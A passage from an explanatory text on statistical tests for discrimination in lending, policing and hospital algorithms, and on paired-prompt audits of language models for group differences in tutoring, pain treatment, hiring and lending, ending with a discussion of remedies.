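| Same bar | 90%, 90% | 800, 600 | 95%, 92% |
| Lower bar for group 1 | 80%, 90% | 1,000, 600 | 92%, 92% |
| Higher bar for group 2 | 90%, 98% | 800, 150 | 95%, 98% |

When the lender applies the same bar to both groups, group 1's borrowers repay more often because more of them are far above it. An auditor using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the lender was stricter with group 1. If the lender instead sets a lower bar for group 1 and both groups repay at the same rate, the auditor would miss the double standard, as in the earlier example of refused applicants.

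Researchers call this problem inframarginality, because people well inside the margin distort the average. It also affects medicine. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) notes that infection rates were much higher among Black people than white people. Black patients' tests could therefore come back positive more often even if doctors tested everyone at the same level of suspicion.

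### Combining repayment with approval rates

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) makes the outcome test more reliable by adding a second condition. The auditor concludes that a group faced a higher bar only if the lender approved its applicants less often and those approved repaid more often. Of the three rules in the table, only the higher bar for group 2 meets both conditions.

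The proof has two cases. If group 2's applicants are weaker overall, its borrowers should repay less often under a shared bar, so a higher repayment rate means group 2 faced a higher bar. If its applicants are stronger overall, the lender should approve a larger share of them under a shared bar, so a lower approval rate means the same thing. An auditor who finds both a higher repayment rate and a lower approval rate can therefore conclude that group 2 faced a higher bar without knowing which case is true.

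This requires group 2's share of applicants to rise or fall steadily as the chance of repaying increases, as it does in the table. The assumption can fail when a lender finds it easier to tell good risks from bad ones in one group. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a lender applies a 50% bar to everyone but approves 38% of one group and 50% of the other. Borrowers in the first group repay 67% of the time and those in the second 62%, so the combined test wrongly indicates discrimination. Real data on loans, law school applicants, criminal defendants and police stops nearly satisfied the assumption. In simulations based on those data, the test was almost always right when it indicated discrimination.

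Gaebler and Goel also applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. The bar here is how suspicious officers must be before they search someone, so a lower bar is worse for the person stopped. In 33 agencies, officers searched Black people more often than white people but found contraband less often. The same was true of Hispanic people in 32 agencies. The outcome test alone would have implied that about a third of the agencies were biased against white people relative to Black people.

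Because of this caution, the test misses some double standards, including the lower bar for group 1. It also does not measure how large a double standard is.

### Estimating the bar

A threshold test estimates the bar itself. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) developed one in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* and applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments. The records give two rates for each race in each department, how often officers searched drivers and how often those searches found contraband. But the model has three unknowns: the average chance that a stopped driver has contraband, how much that chance varies among drivers, and the officers' bar.

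The researchers filled the gap by assuming that drivers' chances follow a particular family of curves, and that the average and the spread each combine one component for the driver's race with another for the department. They could then infer the missing information by comparing departments.

They estimated that officers searched white drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 15%. The estimated threshold was 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), so the outcome test indicated bias against white drivers. The threshold test instead estimated a lower threshold for Black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%). Officers may have found it easier to identify which Black drivers were carrying contraband, since stops of Black drivers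 were three times as likely to lead to a search based on something suspicious the officer had seen.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. Simoiu and colleagues give an example in which the same search and success rates are consistent with a threshold that is five percentage points lower or higher for one group. The data from a single department was not enough to determine which was true. Jung and colleagues add that the method takes considerable statistical knowledge, which discourages auditors from using it.

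### Tests at the margin

A marginal outcome test compares only people near the bar. Suppose a lender assigns applications to loan officers at random. In one group, a strict officer approves 780 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 733 repay, and a more lenient officer approves 800 of 1,000 similar applicants, of whom 751 repay. The 20 extra loans produce 18 extra repayments, so applicants near the bar have about a 90% chance of repaying. The auditor repeats the calculation for the other group and compares the two rates.

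Like the Michigan foster care study, the calculation assumes that officers affect the outcome only through the decision itself. It also assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. *Leniency Designs* (2025) warns that when there are many officers, estimates of each officer's leniency are noisy, and that this noise can bias the result. It recommends a version of the calculation that removes this bias.

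A more basic objection is that officers may care about more than repayment. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2024), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, show that outcome tests are logically invalid under a flexible model of how people decide. If officers also care about how long a file takes to process, for example, the applicants they are undecided about will not all have the same chance of repaying. The average chance among those applicants can then differ between groups even if the officers are unbiased.

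Hull's *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* is more favourable, concluding that the test can show that a decision-maker is not ranking people by an accurate prediction of the outcome. However, the cause could be a bad prediction rather than prejudice. Hull also does not count the use of accurate predictions based partly on race as bias, although a lender that used them would be committing disparate treatment.

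When software decides every application by one formula, auditors have no strict and lenient loan officers to compare. A lender could create a similar comparison by approving a few randomly chosen applicants from just below its cutoff, but few lenders would do this voluntarily.

### An online lender's profits

A profit test can avoid the problem when a lender sets a different interest rate for each borrower. The lender can accept riskier applicants by charging them more. If it faces competition and cares only about its expected return, it should price every loan to earn the same return. Each group's average return then equals the return on its marginal loans.

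Coots, Bartlett and colleagues used this reasoning in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (December 2025), an audit of a large US lending platform that decided approvals and interest rates automatically. The platform gave the researchers records of 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, with every monthly repayment and all the applicant data that its risk model used. It also supplied 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023.

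US lenders are not allowed to collect race or gender for loans of this kind. The platform therefore used surname and location to estimate the probability that each borrower belonged to each racial group, and used first names to estimate gender. The researchers weighted the loans by these probabilities.

They measured profit by the annualized internal rate of return, the yearly rate at which the repayments are worth exactly what the lender paid out. For example, a lender that pays out $1,000 and gets back $1,083 a year later earns 8.3%. Defaults lower the return and higher interest rates raise it.

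| Borrowers | Average interest rate | Default rate | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

The returns suggest that the platform overcharged women and undercharged Black borrowers, relative to their risk. An auditor who compared only interest rates would not detect this. Women paid nearly the same rate as men but defaulted less often. Black borrowers paid more than white borrowers, but not enough to cover the higher losses on their loans.

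The gap of 0.8 percentage points between women and men is modest in dollar terms. The average woman borrowed $9,418 and her balance fell each month, so the gap comes to very roughly $40 a year.

Coots and colleagues considered several other explanations. The platform deliberately sought higher returns on riskier loans, which could create a gap without any mistake. But its target returns were higher for men than for women and for Black borrowers than for white ones, so this policy should have produced the opposite pattern. Men and Black borrowers might also have been better at shopping around. To check this, the researchers estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer. The pattern was the same, though the estimate required some extrapolation to people who never took a loan.

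The platform might also have charged more to people who were less likely to look elsewhere. That would explain the gap but not excuse it, because US courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for disparities in credit.

The test can miss discrimination in loan refusals. A lender that rejected Black applicants at random but priced the remaining loans correctly would earn the same return from every group. Errors in guessing race probably make the racial gap look smaller than it is.

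Returns also measure the lender's gain rather than the borrower's. The 7.7% figure suggests that Black borrowers got cheap loans for their level of risk, but more than one in eight of them defaulted, and some may have been better off without a loan.

### A correction the lender may not make

The audit traced at least part of the gap to errors in predicting default. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same applicant data, without race or gender. They then checked whether the model was well calibrated, meaning, for example, that 10% of borrowers assigned a 10% risk of default do default. It was well calibrated for men and for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but it underestimated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overestimated women's.

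The platform's prices suggest that its own score had the same fault. Among borrowers paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. The cause is unclear, but groups may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends when money is short, which a credit file does not show.

Adding race and gender to the model fixed its calibration but hardly changed its overall accuracy. The chance that it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer rose from 66.5% to 66.7%. A lender that monitored only overall accuracy would be unlikely to notice the calibration errors.

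The researchers also estimated how the corrected model would change lending:

| Group | Change in approval rate, in points | Change in average interest rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −3 | +0.8 |
| Other racial and ethnic groups | about +1 | about 0 |
| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Women | +1.5 | about 0 |

Women would therefore gain more approvals but not lower rates on average, while Black borrowers and men would pay more.

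US law forbids this correction because it would base credit decisions partly on race and gender. As in Manhart, individuals would pay according to their group's average. A Black applicant with an excellent record would pay more because other Black borrowers default more often than their files predict.

Leaving the model unchanged also carries a legal risk. Coots and colleagues argue that price gaps unrelated to creditworthiness could amount to disparate impact. The CFPB's 2026 rule made that claim harder to bring under the federal credit statute, but the ban on using race and sex remains.

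Using race to predict risk is easier to defend when everyone wants the prediction to be accurate. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) discuss using age, body mass index and race to screen for diabetes. They cite researchers who argue that including race, though controversial, makes the estimates more precise and more equitable. A patient gains nothing from a wrong estimate of their diabetes risk, but a borrower gets a cheaper loan when a lender underestimates their risk.

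The platform could instead look for other facts about applicants that predict default and explain the differences between groups. Coots and colleagues do not know what those facts would be or whether a lender could collect them.

### Testing whether a better rule exists

A decision-maker can defend a treatment gap by arguing that no other rule would serve its purpose as well, and in a disparate-impact case the other side can answer with a less discriminatory alternative. Both arguments depend on which rules are possible. *Algorithm Design: A Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2026) describes the limit as a frontier, the set of results that cannot be made both fairer and more accurate. If a rule falls short of the frontier, another rule could be both fairer and more accurate, so the decision-maker cannot claim that accuracy requires the whole gap.

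The frontier depends on what information the algorithm may use. Liang and colleagues call the information skewed if even the algorithm that is best for one group makes more errors for that group than for the other. They prove that when the information is not skewed, a regulator who wants both fairness and accuracy always does worse by banning group identity as an input. An auditor looking for a lawful alternative may still have to exclude group identity.

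Auerbach, Liang and colleagues turned the search into a statistical test in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024). An algorithm is improvable if another one, from a class the auditor allows, would reduce the gap between groups without making decisions less accurate. The null hypothesis, which the auditor tries to reject, is that no such algorithm exists. The test works as follows:

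1. Choose the measures of accuracy and unfairness, and the class of algorithms to search. The class might exclude any that use race.
2. Split the records at random into two parts.
3. Use one part to find the most promising alternative.
4. Use the other part to compare the alternative with the current algorithm, and calculate a p-value, which is small if an improvement this large would be unlikely under the null hypothesis.
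5. Repeat with new random splits, and base the verdict on the median p-value.

The split guards against mistaking luck for improvement. An auditor who compared 100 alternatives, each exactly as good as the current algorithm, would expect about five to look significantly better at the 5% level. The auditor therefore tests only the best alternative from the search on the second part of the records, which played no role in choosing it.

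Using the median p-value stops an auditor from trying many splits and reporting the most convenient one. A cutoff of 2.5% for the median keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, even though the splits reuse the same records. If the null hypothesis is true, each split has at most a 2.5% chance of giving a p-value that low. On average, then, at most 2.5% of the splits do so, and the chance that at least half of them do cannot exceed 5%.

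### The hospital algorithm

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a well-known algorithm that a large US hospital used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had exposed its racial bias in 2019. The programme was for patients with serious health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' future health costs. Patients with scores in the top 3% joined automatically, and the hospital flagged the rest of the top 45% to their doctors, who could enrol them if there was room.

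Costs were a poor stand-in for needs because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score, and those the algorithm selected had considerably more chronic illnesses than the white patients it selected. An auditor who checked only how well the scores predicted costs could have missed the problem.

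When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by patients' health, they rejected the null hypothesis. The hospital could have reduced the disparity without choosing patients less accurately, so accuracy did not justify all of it.

When they measured accuracy by costs instead, they could no longer reject the null hypothesis. This makes sense because the algorithm's developers had built it to predict costs, and an alternative would have to match it at that task. The same algorithm can therefore look indefensible or necessary depending on how the auditor measures accuracy.

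The auditor should choose the measure before running the test, based on the programme's purpose. For a programme meant to help sick patients, the measure is health. If the hospital's purpose were to save money, costs would be more relevant, but it should then count the costs that extra care would *prevent*, which may differ from the costs a patient will incur. A lender faces a similar choice between measuring repayment and measuring profit.

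### When the search finds nothing

Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not establish that the current algorithm is the best available. There may be no better one, or the auditor may have searched badly or had too few records to confirm a real improvement. A company that audits itself has a reason to search lazily, because a weak search makes its algorithm look necessary. A regulator could ask which models the company tried and run its own search.

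*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a search among similar models can miss. In a small example, ten people compete for five places, and six of them are qualified. Two equally good models each choose four qualified people and one unqualified person. There are 60 ways to do that, and the two models produce only two of them.

The researchers then tested the idea on a partly synthetic version of the hospital's data. In each simulation, a hospital chose among 1,000 patients, and a patient qualified if they had at least a set number of chronic illnesses in the following year. They used four methods to generate models that were about equally good at predicting who would qualify, typically around 1,000 models per method. Even in the least unequal selection from these models, the chosen Black patients had about 1.2 times as many chronic illnesses as the chosen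 white patients. Another selection, with just as many qualified patients, would have lowered the ratio to about 0.9.

However, the hospital could not have made that selection. To construct it, Jain and colleagues ranked patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, which nobody knew when the places were available. The selection proves that a less unequal set of equally qualified patients existed, but not that any rule could have found it in advance.

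The ratio of 1.2 is also hard to interpret. Jain and colleagues call their comparison a threshold test, but it compares the average illness of the patients selected, as an outcome test does. If more of the Black patients had many illnesses, the Black patients selected would be sicker on average even if the threshold were the same for everyone. To find out whether the threshold was higher for Black patients, an auditor would have to compare the patients in each group who only just got a place.

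## Auditing language models that answer groups differently

A language model that tutors a pupil or advises a patient makes a treatment decision with every reply. The outcome is what the pupil learns or how the patient recovers. Some models also approve loans and set their interest rates. Auditors can study a model's decisions more easily than a doctor's, because they can give the model the same case hundreds of times and change only the patient's race. Measuring how the decisions affected people is much harder.

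### Paired prompts and random variation

The usual method is a paired-prompt audit:

1. Write a realistic request, such as a patient's symptoms or a loan application.
2. Make copies that differ only in the person's identity, either stated outright or implied by a name.
3. Send each copy to the model several times, in separate conversations.
4. Compare the answers across identities, and check whether they differ more than repeated answers to an identical prompt.

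Because the rest of the prompt stays fixed, the audit estimates a direct treatment gap. It misses any gap caused by groups asking different questions or writing in different dialects.

Models generate text partly at random, so two answers will normally differ somewhat. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) show in *AgentFairBench* how easily an auditor can misjudge this randomness. Suppose a model's score for one job applicant varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. Two runs of the same prompt then differ by about 4.5 points on average. If the auditor tries six identities, the gap between the highest and lowest scores will average about 10 points even if the model ignores identity, because the extremes of six random scores lie further apart than two random scores do. With normally distributed noise, the average gap across six scores is 2.25 times the average gap between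 two. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues took a ratio of about 2.4 for substantial disparity. The right comparison is between the spread across six identities and the spread across six runs of the same prompt.

The choice of name can also create a false result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used two names for each group. Google's Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's, but nearly all of the difference came from one white male name, Greg Baker. An audit that used only that name for white men would have seemed to show a bias against them. Names can also suggest class or nationality as well as race. When Morla and colleagues asked two models about the Hispanic names in their study, one model described them as foreign-born in 70% of ratings and the other in 100%. An explicit label is clearer,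 but it may lead the model to give a guarded answer that an ordinary user would not get.

### Career advice in different tones

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) sent 30 requests for career advice to an early-2024 version of GPT-4 and to Llama 3.1 70B. They repeated each request for eight kinds of user, covering every combination of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. Neither model refused anyone, so an audit that counted only refusals would have found equal treatment.

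The tone varied, however. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger men than with older US-born women. The paper defines its published averages as rates per 100 words, but they look like counts per answer. If so, GPT-4 used 22 hedging words in its 30 answers to younger US-born men and 12 in its 30 answers to older US-born women.

That is weak evidence of a treatment gap. The researchers collected one answer per prompt, so they could not measure how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. They also made 224 comparisons without correcting for the number of tests, and about 11 would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. They describe the results as exploratory.

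Even if the gap were confirmed, we would not know whether it was justified. A cautious answer might discourage someone from asking for a promotion or stop them from making a mistake. The study measured only the answers, and no real user acted on them.

### Lessons for a simulated student

Tutoring quality is closer than tone to what a learner needs. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) built *EduFair-Bench* to test tutoring quality in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They told five AI tutors one of nine possible facts about a student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income. Llama 3.1 8B played the student, and another model judged whether the tutor spotted mistakes, withheld the answer, broke problems into steps, suggested a next step and corrected errors in a suitable tone.

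The researchers measured gaps on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means one group got the better lesson on every question where the lessons differed, and 0 means neither group did better overall. The largest average gaps were in physics, where the gap by first language reached 0.28 with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.21 with GPT-5-mini. Gaps by gender and income were generally smaller.

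Training a model to teach better did not remove the gaps. One of the tutors, TutorRL-7B, is a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training in teaching. In physics, it had a smaller gap than Qwen2.5-7B in the tone of corrections (0.16 against 0.29) but a larger one in spotting mistakes (0.21 against 0.15).

These averages ignore the sign of each gap, so they do not show which group got better lessons. They would also be above zero for a tutor that ignored identity. GPT-5-mini taught only 150 physics questions, and with that few, chance alone would produce an average gap of at least 0.07. Zhao and colleagues treat 0.10 as meaningful, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise, though the largest are less likely to be.

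The study did not measure learning, and in the main test the simulated student had the same command of English whatever first language was indicated to the tutor. If a tutor used simpler words for a second-language learner, the audit could record the difference but could not show that it helped.

### Pain treatment

Young and Matthews described the same patients to 17 models in 24 configurations, which varied in settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering. Their strongest evidence comes from 50 cases that a clinician had written for an earlier audit. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman of each of four races, with identity indicated by either a label or a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid and at what dose.

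The researchers analysed 58,080 responses. None of their 1,386 comparisons with white men remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests in the whole study. Six were significant under a less strict correction, applied separately to each model and measure. In all six, Black patients got higher pain ratings or more offers of opioids than white men, and the prompts identified patients by explicit labels rather than names. In one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. Overall, changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt.

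The evidence of equal treatment is much stronger for pain ratings than for opioids. On the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings passed an equivalence test with a tolerance of a quarter of a point. For opioid offers, the tolerance was 10 percentage points, and nine of 238 differences still did not pass. Ly found a gap of only 1.6 percentage points in doctors' opioid prescriptions for back pain, so models could have a gap that size and pass this audit.

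The choice of model mattered far more. Across models, the share of responses that gave the white male patient the high dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

The patients were fictional, so nobody measured pain relief, side effects or later dependence. Young and Matthews describe the six surviving differences as favouring Black patients, but more opioids are not always better. The clinician also recommended offering the opioid at the low dose in all 50 cases, so the audit could not test whether a model would refuse an opioid to someone who should not have one.

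### Loans, job applications and triage

*AgentFairBench* tests decisions in which people who get the same yes or no can still be treated differently. In lending, the model approves or rejects an application and assigns it one of five interest-rate tiers. In medical triage, it decides whether to escalate a case and rates its urgency. In hiring, it decides whether to advance a candidate and gives a score out of 100.

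Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable models and from Llama 3.1 8B. The names they used suggested men and women who were white, Black or Hispanic. To test for a gap, they shuffled the identity labels within each profile many times and counted how often the groups' average scores were as far apart as in the original data. This test can detect a small, recurring difference even when the spread of scores looks like ordinary noise.

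Four of 34 tests found a difference after correction, all of them in hiring. Candidates with white male names scored lowest in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest-scoring group. In one test, Sonnet advanced 50% of candidates with white male names and 65% of those with Black female names, a ratio below the 80% rule of thumb.

No lending or triage test found a gap in interest rates or urgency. With 12 profiles in each field, those tests would usually have detected a large effect but missed a medium-sized one about half the time. Haiku also approved 94% of the borderline loan applicants, which left little room for approvals to differ.

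The applicants were invented, and no bank or hospital carried out the decisions. The hiring results therefore show a treatment gap but not whether it led to better or worse appointments. The lending results also don't show whether the groups would benefit equally, because identical loan terms can suit one group better than another.

### When the answers should differ

Some groups need different answers. Sudden lower abdominal pain may call for a pregnancy test in a woman but not in a man. A pupil who is still learning English may understand physics better in simpler words. An audit that counts every difference as bias would mark these answers as faults.

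Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) call the ability to recognise such cases "difference awareness". In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, they found that 32 of 37 earlier bias tests for language models rewarded treating all groups alike. They wrote eight new sets of 2,000 questions each, and half the questions in each set call for distinguishing between groups. One question asks which headgear a shop with a no-hats rule could forbid a job applicant to wear. The shop could forbid a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religion.

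They use two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was called for)

Both measures are necessary. A model that always distinguished between groups, and picked the right group whenever there was one, would score 100% (1,000 ÷ 1,000) for difference awareness but only 50% (1,000 ÷ 2,000) for contextual awareness.

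GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B had almost perfect scores on earlier bias tests but rarely scored above 75% on the new ones. Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered their difference awareness. With that instruction, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation said that neither sex was.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models often have difference awareness but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, to decide whether the situation called for a distinction before answering. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But the models often made the first decision badly. Llama 3 8B called for a distinction at least 98.9% of the time in every question set, although only half the questions required one. Some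 of the improvement may therefore come from making distinctions too readily.

These tests check whether a model picks the expected option, not whether anyone benefits. Four of Wang and colleagues' eight sets also depend on disputed value judgments, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. None of the eight covers medical reasons for treating groups differently.

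Different wording can also be a disadvantage. Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, analysed 42,000 medical answers from Llama 3 8B. Answers to Indigenous and intersex patients were harder to read. A standard readability formula put the answers for intersex patients at a school grade level of 24.6, compared with 22.7 for women and 22.5 for men, all above the level of a university graduate. Less readable advice seems unlikely to help anyone, though the study did not test whether patients understood it.

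A difference in treatment that helps a group on average may still be based on the wrong trait. Suppose simpler wording raises test scores by 8 points for pupils with limited English and lowers them by 2 points for fluent pupils, who get less detail. If 30% of immigrant pupils have limited English, simplifying lessons for all immigrant pupils raises their average by 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 2 = 1 point, but 70% of them do worse. If the tutor checked each pupil's English and simplified lessons only for those with limited English, the average would rise by 2.4 points and no pupil would do worse.

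### Why simulated users are a weak substitute

Simulated students are inexpensive. As Zhao and colleagues note, they also let auditors look for bad teaching without exposing children to it, but they differ from real students in the mistakes they make, how long they persist and when they ask for help.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) warns that developers cannot easily tell whether a system built with simulated students is reliable unless they verify the simulated students first. It uses 2,000 real tutoring dialogues for comparison. Models struggle to imitate, among other things, how human learners improve quickly at first and then more slowly with practice. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) adds that a tutor trained on a simulated learner may pick up shortcuts, such as replies that get the right answer out of a model but may teach a child nothing.

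Simulation is even less reliable for comparing groups. If the auditor tells a simulated student that it is an immigrant, its reactions will reflect the associations with immigrants it learned from its training data. Simpler wording could then appear to help immigrants only because the tutor and the simulated student share a stereotype. *EduFair-Bench* used Llama 3.1 8B as both the student and one of the tutors.

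Records of real patients are better evidence. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage that took patients' outcomes into account. In that audit, models made harmful changes in priority when a record mentioned homelessness or psychiatric history, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance. Such records can show which patients turned out to be seriously ill, but not how patients would have fared if staff had followed the model's advice.

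### A trial that records answers and results

Suppose a school wants to know whether its AI tutor should teach pupils differently according to their first language. A trial could work like this:

1. The school fixes the model and its settings, and tests every pupil's English and knowledge of the subject.
2. It randomly gives half of each language group lessons written for native English speakers, and the other half lessons written for second-language learners. Each pupil keeps the same version for the whole course.
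3. At every turn, the system also writes the reply that the other version would have given, and saves it without showing it to the pupil. Auditors rerun some prompts to measure random variation.
4. Several weeks after the course, the pupils solve new problems without the tutor.

The saved replies show the treatment gap, and the test scores show the benefit. The table gives invented average scores.

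| Pupils' first language | Lessons for native speakers | Lessons for second-language learners | Effect of the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Another language | 58 | 64 | +6 |

In this example each group does best with the version written for it, so the difference in treatment has a justification even though the groups' scores remain unequal. If second-language learners scored 58 with both versions, the special version would achieve nothing, and if they scored 54 with it, it would be lowering their scores. The English test would also show whether fluency predicts the benefit better than first language does. If so, the tutor could satisfy benefit fairness by choosing lessons according to fluency.

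If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 3-point effect within each group takes about 390 pupils per version in each group, or roughly 1,570 in total. Detecting a 3-point difference between the two groups' benefits takes twice as many pupils.

A trial of medical advice needs more protection for its participants. Doctors should review both replies before a patient sees either, and the trial should assign replies at random only when both are medically acceptable. It should not, for example, withhold advice about a pregnancy test from a woman who may need one. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial if one version is causing harm.

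| | Tutoring | Advice about pain |
|---|---|---|
| What to record about the reply | Hints, corrections, answers given away | Treatment and dose suggested, urgency, reading level |
| Main outcome | Score on new problems weeks later, without the tutor | Pain and ability to carry out daily activities after a week |
| Other outcomes | Finishing the course, continuing with the subject | Side effects, emergency visits, opioid use months later |
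| Poor substitute | Correct answers during the lesson | Whether the patient liked the reply |

The number of correct answers during the lesson is a poor measure of learning because a tutor can raise it by giving the solution away. Similarly, patients may like a reassuring reply that sends them home when they need urgent care.

Medical trials may also need more people, because serious outcomes are rarer. If 10% of patients normally make an emergency visit, detecting a change of two percentage points takes about 3,500 patients per version in each group.

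The results apply to the model and settings in the trial. When Young and Matthews ran Gemma 3 through a commercial provider instead of on their own computer, it recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often. After changing a model, a developer can rerun the paired prompts to see whether its answers have changed enough to require a new trial. Rerunning the prompts is cheap. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for all the responses they bought from commercial providers.

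## Choosing a remedy: whose treatment should change

Suppose an auditor concludes that nothing justifies the $1,000 bonus the invented lender adds to loans in group 1. The lender also offers everyone 20 cents per dollar of income. It could deal with the bonus in several ways:

| Remedy | Average loan, group 1 | Average loan, group 2 | Total lent to 2,000 borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $7,000 | $17 million |
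| Raise group 2: everyone gets the bonus | $10,000 | $8,000 | $18 million |
| Lower group 1: nobody gets the bonus | $9,000 | $7,000 | $16 million |
| New rule: everyone gets $500 | $9,500 | $7,500 | $17 million |

Each remedy closes the direct gap but leaves the $2,000 gap that comes through income. To close that too, the lender would have to stop basing loans on income, for example by lending everyone $8,500.

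The right remedy depends on what the treatment does. If larger loans help people in group 2 buy vans they can use to earn their repayments, the lender should increase that group's loans. If larger loans mostly push people into default, increasing them for group 2 would harm more people. An auditor who has measured only the treatment gap can't tell which remedy is better.

When the treatment is beneficial, lowering one group's treatment to match the other's is hard to defend, because it harms that group without helping anyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection to equality. The law sometimes allows levelling down. If Robert Mathews had won his case over Social Security benefits, the government would have reduced other people's payments rather than increased his. But the US Equal Pay Act forbids employers to cut anyone's wages in order to comply.

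The aim of a remedy also affects how much utility the lender loses. *First-See-Then-Design* compares two aims using the German Credit data, with separate lending rules for each group. The lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility when the aim was to make the worse-off group as well off as possible, but less than 75% when the aim was to remove the difference between the groups entirely. These percentages depend on the values that the researchers assigned to each combination of decision and repayment. The two aims also differ in principle, because a lender can remove a difference by harming the better-off group without helping the worse-off one.

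### Giving men women's loan terms

Majumdar and colleagues tested a lowering remedy on Home Credit and German Credit. Their general method changes the terms of the disadvantaged group, provided that the group's repayment does not get worse. Although women had the smaller loans, the researchers left those loans alone and changed men's terms, because their model predicted that women's terms would help men repay, while men's terms would do little for women. They gave each man the terms the model predicted he would have received as a woman.

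They compared the bank's expected loss, which is the chance of default times the loan amount, with the interest a borrower would expect to pay.

| Data and group | Bank's expected loss per loan | Expected interest per borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Home Credit, women | 586,693 rupees | 290,209 rupees |
| Home Credit, men on their own terms | 576,590 rupees | 422,114 rupees |
| Home Credit, men on women's terms | 568,157 rupees | 391,111 rupees |
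| German Credit, women | 1,221 marks | 312 marks |
| German Credit, men on their own terms | 1,164 marks | 496 marks |
| German Credit, men on women's terms | 940 marks | 394 marks |

In the Home Credit data, giving men the same terms as women cut the bank's losses on men by 1.5% and the interest men paid by 7%. In the German Credit data, it cut those losses by 19% and the interest by 21%. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that both the bank and its borrowers benefit.

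That conclusion is too generous. Both measures grow with the size of the loan, so a bank that lent nothing would get a perfect score of zero on each. And the interest a borrower saves is income the bank loses. On the published Home Credit figures, the bank would give up about 31,000 rupees of interest per man to avoid about 8,400 rupees of expected losses. It would come out ahead only in German Credit, where it would avoid 224 marks of losses and give up 102 marks of interest. (Neither sum includes what the bank could earn by lending the spare money to someone else.)

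The interest figures also depend on assumptions, because the data lack some of the loan terms. The researchers assumed 15-year loans in Home Credit and a 10% interest rate for everyone in German Credit. The Home Credit amounts are hard to reconcile. If one man in ten defaults, an expected loss of 577,000 rupees implies an average loan of about 5.8 million rupees. Interest of 422,000 rupees over 15 years would then be less than half a percent of the loan per year.

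The remedy gives no woman a larger loan, so if the original harm was that women had less money to invest in a business or a home, all of that harm remains. It also does not give men and women the same terms on average. In Home Credit, men's expected interest, which the researchers calculated from the loan terms alone, is still about a third higher than women's.

A bank could instead raise the amounts it offers women and let them borrow less if they prefer. If one woman in ten now defaults, the model's estimates for Home Credit imply that giving women men's terms would cause about two or three more defaults per 1,000 women. The German Credit estimates are based on too few borrowers to be a useful guide.

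Whichever group's terms change, the lender should also update its risk scores. A model trained on old loans will overestimate the risk of people who defaulted because their loans were too large. When Majumdar and colleagues recalculated men's risk using the loan terms women received, it fell, especially in the German Credit dataset.

### When equal treatment and equal outcomes can hold together

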